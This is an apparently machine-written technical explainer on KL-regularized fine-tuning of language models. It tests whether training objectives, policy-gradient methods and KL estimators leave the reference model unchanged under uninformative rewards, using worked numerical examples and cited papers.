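# Fine-Tuning Objectives That Keep the Reference Model as a Fixed Point

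## Reference models and KL-regularized fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model. Developers load a saved set of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, and adjust them until the model's responses score better on some measure, such as the judgment of human raters or a program that checks answers to math problems. Many training methods also keep a frozen copy of the checkpoint, called the reference model, and compare the model being trained with it throughout the run.

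At the start of such a run, the two copies are identical. If every response earns the same score, there is nothing to learn, and under some training objectives the model stays where it is, apart from sampling noise. The reference model is then a fixed point, meaning a policy at which the expected training update is zero. Other objectives change the weights anyway. This difference is easy to miss on paper because two objectives with the same best solution can differ in this way.

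### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To answer a prompt $x$, it draws one token, appends it, and repeats until the response $y$ is complete, so the probability of a whole response is a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Most of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The language model is the policy and a response is an action. The setting is simpler than in most reinforcement learning, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the standard setup, the prompt comes from a dataset, the model responds once, and the whole response receives one number, the reward.

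The network does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a raw score, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Write $\ell(s,a)$ for the logit of token $a$ after text $s$. Then

$$\log \pi(a\mid s)=\ell(s,a)-v(s),\qquad v(s)=\log\sum_{a'}\exp \ell(s,a').$$

The subtracted quantity $v(s)$ is the log-partition. With three tokens and logits 2, 1 and 0, the log-partition is about 2.41 and the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits also raises the log-partition by 5, so the probabilities stay the same. The logits therefore contain one number per position that has no effect on what the model writes. This is harmless for sampling, but it can cause problems when a loss (a quantity that training tries to make small) uses the logits themselves.

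A classic reinforcement learning agent begins with random weights and learns by trial and error, but a language model with random weights would produce gibberish, and almost no response would earn a reward worth learning from. Fine-tuning therefore starts from a copy of a trained checkpoint. Further training can erase what that checkpoint has learned, which is Lambert's reason for limiting how far the policy may move from the reference model. The reference model is usually the checkpoint that has just finished supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example responses. Lambert mentions earlier reinforcement learning checkpoints as an alternative, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also treats the starting model as the common choice rather than a requirement.

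### The objective

The standard way to combine a reward with a reference model is to subtract a penalty:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the reward the policy earns on average. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

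$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The quantity inside the brackets is the log-ratio of a response, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give that response the same probability. Since a response's probability is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and implementations usually spread the penalty across tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The weight $\beta$ (beta) scales the penalty, so a larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference model.

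The KL divergence averages over the policy's responses, so it penalizes responses that are likely under the policy but unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gives a response probability zero, any policy that can produce it incurs an infinite penalty. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this to restrict the search for an optimum to responses the reference model can produce. In practice, the probabilities are tiny rather than zero. If a policy gives probability one half to a response that has probability one in a billion under the reference model, that response alone adds about 10 units of KL divergence. At a beta of 0.1, this is a penalty of one unit of reward.

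The formula came to language models from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) traces it to work by Kappen and Todorov in the mid-2000s. In an influential early application, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues initialized the policy as a pretrained GPT-2 model and trained it on a reward learned from human comparisons. They used the penalty to keep the policy varied and to keep its responses in the range where the learned reward is still accurate. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because the raters judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

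Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make a sharper case for the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-reward response, or splits it among several if they tie. This would happen even with a flawless reward, because variety does not itself raise the expected reward.

### The optimum

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Collect both terms under one average and write the reward as $\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$:

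$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all responses, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

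The first term does not depend on the policy. If beta is positive, the second is optimal only when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimum is unique, and it is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by beta. Dymetman proves the result in this form, and Cohen, Zhang and colleagues derive the same identity in *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025).

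The same structure holds for each token. Cohen and colleagues show that the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each next token by $\exp(A/\beta)$. The term $A$, computed from soft Q-values, measures how much that token improves the prospects of the response. A soft Q-value is the value of choosing a token when all later choices are optimal under the penalty. *Advantage Matching* (2026) gives a matching token-level result and notes that the optimum is unique at each step.

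Training is still necessary when the formula is known, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that even estimating this sum takes a lot of computation.

### Three responses

In a simple example of the formula, there are three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model. The first has reward 1 and the others have reward 0.

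At beta 1, the first response has weight $0.5\times e\approx1.359$ and the other two keep weights 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.859, gives the optimal probabilities. At beta 0.1, the factor on the first response is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the other two have almost no probability.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, beta 1 | Optimum, beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
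| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.161 | 0.00003 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.00002 |

B remains one and a half times as likely as C at either setting. Because their rewards are equal, the optimum has the same B-to-C odds as the reference model.

At beta 1, the reference model scores 0.5 on the objective, because its reward is 0.5 and its penalty is zero. The optimal policy scores 0.620. A policy that always gives response A gets the full reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.693, so it scores 0.307, which is lower than the reference model's score.

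If B and C earn the reward instead of A, the optimum approaches 0, 0.6 and 0.4 as beta shrinks toward zero. This limit is the reference model restricted to correct responses, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. When beta is exactly zero, any split between B and C scores as well as the filtered model. He warns that a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and argues that lowering beta then tends to concentrate the policy on a few correct responses.

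These numbers describe the optimum, and a finite run may stop well short of it. Ziegler and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 on one summarization task and 0.03 on another, with rewards scaled to unit variance on the starting model's outputs. In a separate experiment with a known reward, they compared their trained policies with an estimate of the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence. A significant gap remained after two million sampled continuations, though longer training mostly closed it.

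### When the reward says nothing

If every reward is zero, each factor $\exp(0/\beta)$ equals 1, the sum $Z$ equals 1, and the optimal policy is the reference model, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, and 0.2. If every response earns the same reward $c$, all three weights are multiplied by $\exp(c/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z$ removes that factor. The constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues state the general rule that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

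If the reward is a coin flip independent of the response, every response has the same average reward, so in expectation the reward behaves like a constant. In any particular batch, some responses will still get higher rewards by chance.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as Bayesian inference. They treat the reference model as a prior belief about which responses are good and the reward as evidence, so the optimum is the updated belief given by Bayes' rule. If the reward favors no response over another, the belief does not change and the reference model remains the optimum. Dymetman's concern about what a network can represent does not apply in this case, because the policy starts as an exact copy of the optimum.

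This argument requires a positive beta, which is not always used in practice. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026, but that many recipes for training reasoning models turn it off. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* cites several works that found better performance without the penalty. If beta is zero and the reward is constant, every policy is equally good. The reference model is still a fixed point of the expected update, but so is every other policy, and nothing pulls a policy back once noise has moved it.

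### One optimum, several losses

An optimum is a destination. Training gets there, if it does, by small steps along a gradient, the direction in the space of weights in which the objective rises fastest. For the objective above, the gradient takes the form

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the score of a response, its reward minus beta times its log-ratio. Training samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The baseline $b(x)$ is often the average score for the prompt. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a response scored than is typical for the prompt.

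The formula requires responses sampled from the current policy, which makes the training on-policy. Off-policy training uses responses from another source, such as an earlier checkpoint or human writers. Lambert notes that in work on preference data, "on-policy" often also covers responses the model wrote before the current stage of training began.

Following this gradient is one of several methods that should, in theory, reach $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of the log-ratio, which gave them a loss for training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model. Cohen and colleagues instead fit sums of log-ratios to observed rewards, and prove that in their setup losses on the policy and losses on the values have the same optimum, so a developer can mix them. Others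 treat the logits as soft Q-values and penalize inconsistencies between one token and the next.

Objectives with the same optimum $\pi^*$ can still differ in their first training steps. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward is zero and the policy starts equal to the reference model. The policy gradient is then zero. The paper contrasts this with a Q-learning loss whose minimum is also $\pi^*$, provided the data covers the reference model's possible responses. When training starts from the reference model's logits, this loss is above zero and the weights begin to change.

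This happens because adding the same constant to all the logits at a position changes the log-partition but not the probabilities. The reference model's probabilities are already optimal, but its log-partitions do not satisfy the equation that links one token's value to the next, since its earlier training did not require them to. In principle, the correction could consist only of such constant shifts, but Clavier and colleagues expect that in practice it would probably increase the KL divergence from the reference model without increasing reward.

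A proof that a loss has the right optimum therefore does not show what the first update will be. That has to be computed directly, at the reference model with the reward set to zero.

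## Testing an objective with no reward

The test has three steps.

1. Start the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, with the same weights.
2. Replace the reward or the preference labels with an uninformative signal, one that gives no hint about which response is better.
3. Compute the expected update, averaging over the responses and over any randomness in the signal.

If the result is zero, the reference model is a fixed point of the objective under that signal. "Update" here means the gradient, because an optimizer can change the weights even when the gradient is zero, for example by shrinking them through weight decay. Some training rules are not the gradient of any loss. For these, *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) defines a stationary point in terms of the update itself, and the same definition works here.

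The simplest uninformative signal is a reward of zero for every response, which Clavier and colleagues used to judge their Q-learning losses. A constant reward gives every response to a prompt the same nonzero score. A coin-toss reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the response. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward this way. For preference data, a coin toss determines which of two responses is labeled as preferred. Preference losses usually need a winner and a loser in every pair, so the coin toss is often the only one of these signals that works with them.

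The reference model remains the KL-regularized optimum in all three cases, but the first update can differ between them.

### Three responses of equal length

The running example still uses responses A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and beta at 0.1, but all three responses now have the same length. The policy has one logit per response instead of one per token, to keep the algebra short.

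Almost every objective in this area is built from the gradient of a response's log-probability. With respect to the logits, this gradient is a vector with 1 for that response and 0 for the others, minus the vector of current probabilities.

| Response | Change to logit A | Change to logit B | Change to logit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |

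Suppose we sample the responses from the policy itself, so A appears with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The average change to logit A is $0.5\times0.5-0.3\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0$. The average changes to logits B and C are also zero.

This happens for any policy, because probabilities always sum to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

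*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) proves the identity by induction on response length for policies that generate one token at a time. The average gradient stays zero if every gradient is multiplied by the same number, or by a random number independent of the response. This is why subtracting a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged.

The identity holds only if the responses are sampled from the same distribution whose log-probability the objective differentiates, and the weight on a response does not depend on the response. Most of the failures in this section come from violating one of these conditions.

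### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning makes each response in a dataset more likely. It has no reward to remove, so only the last step of the test applies. If the dataset contains responses in proportions $\mu$, the expected change to the logit of response $y$ is $\mu(y)-\pi(y)$.

If A, B and C are equally common in outside text, the expected update at the reference model is about −0.167 for A, +0.033 for B and +0.133 for C. The policy moves, which is desirable when fine-tuning on new text. If the text comes from the reference model itself, $\mu$ equals $\pi$ and the expected update is zero.

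*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies this second case in real models. The method trains a model on all of its own answers to math questions, right or wrong. The result depends on temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If sampling and training use the same temperature, the expected update at the start of a round is zero. If the sampling temperature is lower, the model trains toward a sharpened version of itself. In the running example, sampling at temperature 0.6 produces A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.608, 0.260 and 0.132, so training at temperature 1 raises the logit of A and lowers the other two.

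With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a schedule that raised the sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1 reached an average score of 55.0 on six math benchmarks. A control run with both temperatures fixed at 1 reached 44.6. The untrained model scored 38.2 at temperature 1 and 43.7 at its best decoding temperature. If the control was also evaluated at temperature 1, as the main runs were, then training did change the model, even though the control's score is close to the untrained model's best.

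One possible cause is that the implementation averages the loss over all the response tokens in a minibatch, while the derivation sums it over the tokens of each response. Li and colleagues show that this mismatch can make the expected update nonzero even at matched temperatures. Suppose two responses are equally likely, one has 10 tokens and the other 20, and each batch holds a single response. Averaging gives each token of the shorter response twice the weight, so the model trains as if that response appeared two-thirds of the time. The running example uses responses of equal length to keep this effect out of the other comparisons.

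### Passing one signal and failing another

A reward of zero is the easiest test to pass, because any objective that multiplies the gradient by the raw reward then has zero gradient on any data. A constant reward of 1 is a better test, because the same objective then makes every response in the batch more likely, which is supervised fine-tuning on samples from whatever produced the batch.

A baseline that is off by a constant has the same effect. Cao and colleagues show that setting the baseline $\delta$ below the group average adds exactly $\delta$ times the supervised fine-tuning gradient, and *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also interprets the shift as imitation of an older policy's responses. Some developers choose this shift deliberately, even though the objective then fails the constant-reward test. Cao and colleagues argue that the extra pull toward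 the data protects the policy from overrating responses that the data barely covers.

More often the failure is accidental. Large training systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, notes that the two can assign different probabilities even with identical weights. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, show that under this mismatch, a plain policy gradient with a constant reward of +1 has a nonzero expected value, which pulls the model being trained toward the generating program's probabilities. If that program samples A, B and C with probabilities 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19, the expected update is +0.02, −0.01 and −0.01. They correct this by subtracting the average gradient under the generating program's probabilities, which makes the expected gradient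 zero again.

Subtracting the average reward also removes a constant reward, because every response then has an advantage of zero. For reward regression, which fits log-ratios to rewards, Zhang does the equivalent by fitting a free intercept for each prompt. The intercept absorbs any reward the responses share.

A reward of zero can still produce a nonzero gradient if the training method gives failed responses a negative weight. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested such a method on a graph-search task that the model could not solve. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the negative gradients became so large that the model ended up repeating a single character. A schedule that began with a coefficient of 0.1 kept the run stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

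A coin-toss reward can reveal a mistake that a constant reward misses. A rule that imitates only the responses scoring above their group's average does nothing under a constant reward, because no response is above average. Under a coin toss, some responses score above average by luck, and the rule imitates them. The table compares four rules on the same outside text as before, in which the three responses are equally common.

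| Training rule | Zero reward | Constant reward | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate every response | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Weight each response by its reward | No update | Moves | Moves |
| Weight by reward minus group average | No update | No update | Zero on average |
| Imitate only above-average responses | No update | No update | Moves |

If the responses are sampled from the policy, all four rules have an expected update of zero under all three signals. A test that uses only these samples would therefore miss the differences between the rules. The test should use the data source planned for the real run.

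### Four outcomes

With zero reward and a policy equal to the reference model, each response in the KL-penalized policy gradient has a score of $0-0.1\times0=0$. Every term in every batch is therefore zero, so the gradient has no noise, regardless of where the data comes from.

Coin-toss rewards produce advantages that average zero, but individual batches still move the policy. Chen and colleagues analyze these rewards in GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others for the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. For a group of eight, their formula gives advantages with an average magnitude of about 0.93, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up random differences just as it does real ones.

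Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this sampling noise to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The size of the fluctuations is proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) finds the same process in simple word-sequence models retrained on their own output. A finite sample can miss rare forms even when nothing selects against them. In the running example, a batch of eight contains no copy of C with probability $0.8^8$, about 17%. A model refitted exactly to that batch would never write C again. A single gradient step changes the model much less, but it also lowers C's logit.

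This noise can determine a run's final policy, even when the reward is informative. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose between two actions with rewards 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, which amounts to adding 1 to both rewards. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but every action the policy tries becomes more likely, including the worse one. At three increasing step sizes, with 100 runs each, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs settled on the worse action. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because the experiment used the natural policy gradient, which takes very large steps for unlikely actions.

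With an uninformative reward and no KL penalty, the expected update is zero at every policy, so nothing pulls a drifting policy back. Rad and colleagues give the example of a grader that approves wrong answers as often as right ones. Testing only at the reference model cannot reveal the problem, but moving the policy slightly and computing the update again can. At probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the KL penalty in the running example gives expected logit changes of −0.0097, +0.0051 and +0.0046, which point back toward the reference model. With beta at zero, all three changes are zero.

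**Nonzero on average.** The policy moves in a consistent direction, though noise can hide this at first. Over $n$ steps, a steady push grows in proportion to $n$, while independent noise grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The mismatch between the two programs above pushes logit A by 0.02 per step. With one response per step, the noise on that logit has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the gap between the programs stayed the same, the push would take roughly 625 steps to match the noise.

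### Fixed points, minima and attracting points

A fixed point does not have to be a minimum, which is a policy where the loss is no higher than at any nearby policy. It also does not have to be an attracting point, which is a policy that training returns to after a small displacement. A model with only two possible responses is enough to show that these three properties differ.

Let $p$ be the probability of the first response, $v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds, and $v_0$ the log-odds under the reference model. If the first response earns $m$ more reward than the second, gradient ascent on the KL-regularized objective moves the log-odds at the rate

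$$\dot v=p(1-p)\big[m-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) uses an equation of this form and shows that the point $v^*=v_0+m/\beta$ is attracting when $\beta$ is positive. With no reward signal, $m$ is zero, so $v^*=v_0$, which is the reference model.

With $m$ still at zero, the reference model's stability depends on beta. When beta is positive, the reference model is an attracting fixed point and a minimum of the penalty. When beta is zero, the loss is flat, so every policy is a fixed point and a minimum, and none is attracting. A sign error in the penalty makes beta effectively negative. The reference model is then still a fixed point and passes the test at step zero, but it is a maximum of the loss, and any displacement from it grows. The second computation, at a slightly displaced policy, catches this error.

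Training can also return to an attracting point very slowly. Near the reference model, a step of size 1 multiplies the displacement by $1-\beta p(1-p)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, the displacement halves in about 27 steps. If the reference model gives the first response a probability of 0.99, halving takes about 700 steps. Very large steps overshoot the reference model by more than the original displacement, so training moves away from it even though it is still a minimum.

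Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own text can be attracting or neutral, depending on whether the frozen reference model or the current policy generates the text. If the policy has drifted to probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, text from the reference model gives an expected update of −0.10, +0.05 and +0.05, which moves the policy back toward its starting point. Text from the current policy gives an expected update of zero. Li and colleagues derive the general result for small displacements: a frozen source produces a restoring force, which cancels when the source moves with the model. The two setups are identical at the first step, when the policy has not yet moved from the reference.

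### Zero updates when the reward is informative

An objective that never updates the model passes every version of the test, so the test needs a second check with a real reward. If response A has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the policy gradient at the reference model is +0.25 for A and −0.15 and −0.10 for the other two. An objective that gives a zero gradient in this case is faulty.

A zero update in a real batch is also weak evidence that the reward is uninformative, because the policy may not have produced a response that earns a reward. Suppose a fourth response, with a probability of one in ten thousand, were the only one with a reward. A batch of eight would miss it more than 99.9% of the time. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes this problem in a simulated auction, where some ways of initializing the policy put nearly all its bids in a range that earns nothing. Most of those runs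 stayed at zero reward from the start because the policy never made a good bid, even though the reward was higher for good bids than for bad ones.

The test also covers only the first update. GRPO and related methods clip the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, but at the first update that ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. Chen and colleagues point out that under random rewards, a first-order calculation without clipping predicts no change in the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The entropy did change in their experiments, and they attribute this mainly to clipping.

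## Policy-gradient objectives

Policy-gradient methods differ mainly in how they weight each response's gradient, $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. When training responses are sampled from the policy itself, the reference model is usually a fixed point under an uninformative reward, but without a KL term, nothing pulls the policy back if it drifts away.

### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, uses the reward itself as the weight. A zero reward therefore leaves the model unchanged, while a constant reward of 1 adds noise that averages to zero. With that constant reward in the running example, the mean change to logit A over a batch of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.18.

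Subtracting a baseline removes this noise. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) compares several baselines. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the others. ReMax subtracts the reward of the response the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. If the reward is constant, both methods give every response a weight of exactly zero.

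GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so a constant reward makes both the numerator and the denominator of the weight zero. Rad and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the weight zero instead of undefined.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards matters more when the reward is almost constant. Suppose a grader gives every response a score of 1 plus random noise of about 0.001. RLOO's weights are then about 0.001, so the policy barely moves, while GRPO's weights are about 1, as they would be if the rewards were coin tosses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the KL-regularized objective must be small when the reward minus the KL penalty varies little between responses. GRPO's updates can be large even then, because the division scales up small differences in reward.

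### PPO and its critic

PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which predicts the final reward from each partial response. Most implementations combine these predictions through generalized advantage estimation, which has a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With zero reward and no discounting of later rewards, the weight on the token chosen after text $s_t$ is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\big[V(s_{t+k+1})-V(s_{t+k})\big],$$

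where $V$ is the critic's prediction and equals zero once the response has ended.

At $\lambda=1$, the sum reduces to $-V(s_t)$, which depends only on the text before the token. It therefore acts as a baseline, and the expected update is zero, however wrong the critic is. At smaller $\lambda$, the sum keeps part of $V(s_{t+1})$, which depends on the token.

Suppose two first tokens are equally likely, and an untrained critic predicts 0.2 after one and 0 after the other. At $\lambda=0$, the expected change to the favored token's logit is $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, even though every reward is zero. At $\lambda=0.95$, more than 99% of that change still remains if the critic keeps predicting 0.2 for another 100 tokens. PPO passes the zero-reward test if $\lambda$ is 1 or the critic already predicts zero, and can fail it otherwise. The effect fades as the critic learns, but the policy has already changed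 by then.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

A KL term can supply the missing restoring force. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. They usually choose one of three formulas from a blog post by John Schulman. With $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$, these are

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

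The first, k1, is the log-ratio. Its average is the KL divergence, but individual values can be negative. The k3 formula adds $w-1$, which averages zero over the policy's responses and so leaves the average unchanged. The added term also keeps every value at or above zero and reduces the noise when the two models are close. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence.

The displaced policy from before gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.0207. For these three outputs, k1 is 0.18, −0.18 and −0.29, while k3 is 0.016, 0.018 and 0.046. Both average 0.0207, and k2 averages 0.0203. k3 looks like the best choice for measuring drift.

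The training gradient, however, depends on where the program puts the estimate. The program can subtract beta times the estimate from the reward and treat the result as a fixed number, or it can put the estimate in the loss and differentiate it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives PPO as the typical case of k1 in the reward and GRPO as the typical case of k3 in the loss.

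An estimator of the KL divergence can have the right average but the wrong gradient. Changing the policy affects the average by changing both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that differentiating the estimate misses the change in how often responses occur. Putting the estimate in the reward instead misses the change in the estimate itself.

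The table shows all six combinations at $\beta = 0.1$ with zero reward. Each update is $-\beta$ times the coefficient times $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$. The displaced policy produces A more often than the reference model does, and B and C less often, so a correct update lowers the logit of A and raises the other two.

| Estimator and placement | Coefficient | Change to logit A from one sample of A, at the reference model | Expected change to logits A, B and C, at the displaced policy |
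|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | $-\log w$ | 0 | −0.0097, +0.0051, +0.0046 |
| k1 in loss | $1$ | −0.05 | 0, 0, 0 |
| k2 in reward | $\tfrac12(\log w)^2$ | 0 | +0.0002, +0.0001, −0.0003 |
| k2 in loss | $-\log w$ | 0 | −0.0097, +0.0051, +0.0046 |
| k3 in reward | $w-1-\log w$ | 0 | +0.0003, +0.0001, −0.0004 |
| k3 in loss | $1-w$ | 0 | −0.0100, +0.0050, +0.0050 |

All six objectives have an expected update of zero at the reference model, so they pass the basic test, but only three move the displaced policy back toward it.

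Two of those three, k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss, have the same coefficient. Liu and colleagues prove that both give the exact gradient of the KL divergence when the policy generates the responses. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same result for k2, which it describes as having the wrong value but the right gradient.

Even estimates of the exact gradient are noisy away from the reference model, because the log-ratio varies between responses. A baseline computed from rewards alone does not remove this noise. Huang and colleagues show that the baseline that minimizes the variance of the estimate is an average of the reward minus the KL penalty, with more weight on responses with larger gradients.

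### Noise without a pull

With k1 in the loss, the gradient does not depend on the reference model. The reference log-probability is a constant, so differentiating $\log\pi-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ leaves only $\nabla\log\pi$. At the reference model, one sample of A changes the three logits by −0.05, +0.03 and +0.02, but the expected change over samples of A, B and C is zero.

The same cancellation happens at every policy, so this penalty never pulls the policy back toward the reference model. Raising beta to hold the policy closer only adds noise. Adam, the usual optimizer, can make this worse because it rescales gradients by their recent size. If the reward is uninformative and this noise is the only gradient, a small beta does not keep the steps small.

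Tang and Munos tested this without any reward. They built policies over 100 responses, started them away from the reference policy, and trained them to reduce the KL divergence from it, using four samples per step. The KL divergence grew with k1 in the loss, fell with the correct gradient, and fell more slowly with k3 in the loss. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on math problems, where k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL divergence, regardless of beta.

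### What k3 does in each place

With k3 in the loss, the expected gradient for each logit is $\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Apart from the factor beta, this is the same update as supervised fine-tuning on text from the frozen reference model. It also pulls the policy back toward the reference, but it minimizes the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's responses, instead of the reverse KL.

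Near the reference model the two directions almost agree, as the table shows. They separate when the reward is informative. Tang and Munos give the optimum for the forward penalty as

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda^*-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If A earns a reward of 1 and beta is 1, this gives A a probability of 0.707, close to the 0.731 under the usual objective. At beta 0.1 it gives A only 0.952, while the usual optimum gives 0.99995. If the reward is constant, both formulas return the reference model.

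The strength of the pull also differs far from the reference model. If the policy gives probability one half to a response that has probability one in a billion under the reference model, the coefficient is about 20 for k1 in the reward, but it cannot exceed 1 for k3 in the loss. If a response has become 100 times rarer than under the reference model, the coefficient is −4.6 for k1 and −99 for k3. Liu and colleagues therefore expect k3 in the loss to restrain large increases in probability too weakly and to produce occasional very large updates.

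Putting k3 in the reward causes a more serious problem. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that its expected gradient is the usual KL gradient minus the forward KL gradient. Near the reference model, the two nearly cancel and leave only a second-order term, so halving the displacement cuts the update to about a quarter. The update may also point the wrong way. In the table, it raises the probability of A, which is already too high, and lowers that of C, which is already too low.

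The two-response model explains why. Let $p_0$ be the first response's probability under the reference model and $\delta$ the amount by which the policy's probability exceeds it. With zero reward, the log-odds move at the approximate rate

$$\dot v\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,p_0(1-p_0)\left[\frac{1}{p_0^2}-\frac{1}{(1-p_0)^2}\right]\delta^2.$$

Because $\delta$ appears squared, the update makes the rarer response less likely whichever way the policy has moved. This brings the policy back toward the reference model if it was producing that response too often, but moves it further away if too rarely. A run that starts at the reference model has zero gradient, but noise from any other source can push it to the unstable side. The same is true of k2 in the reward, which nearly equals k3 for small displacements.

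### Responses with many tokens

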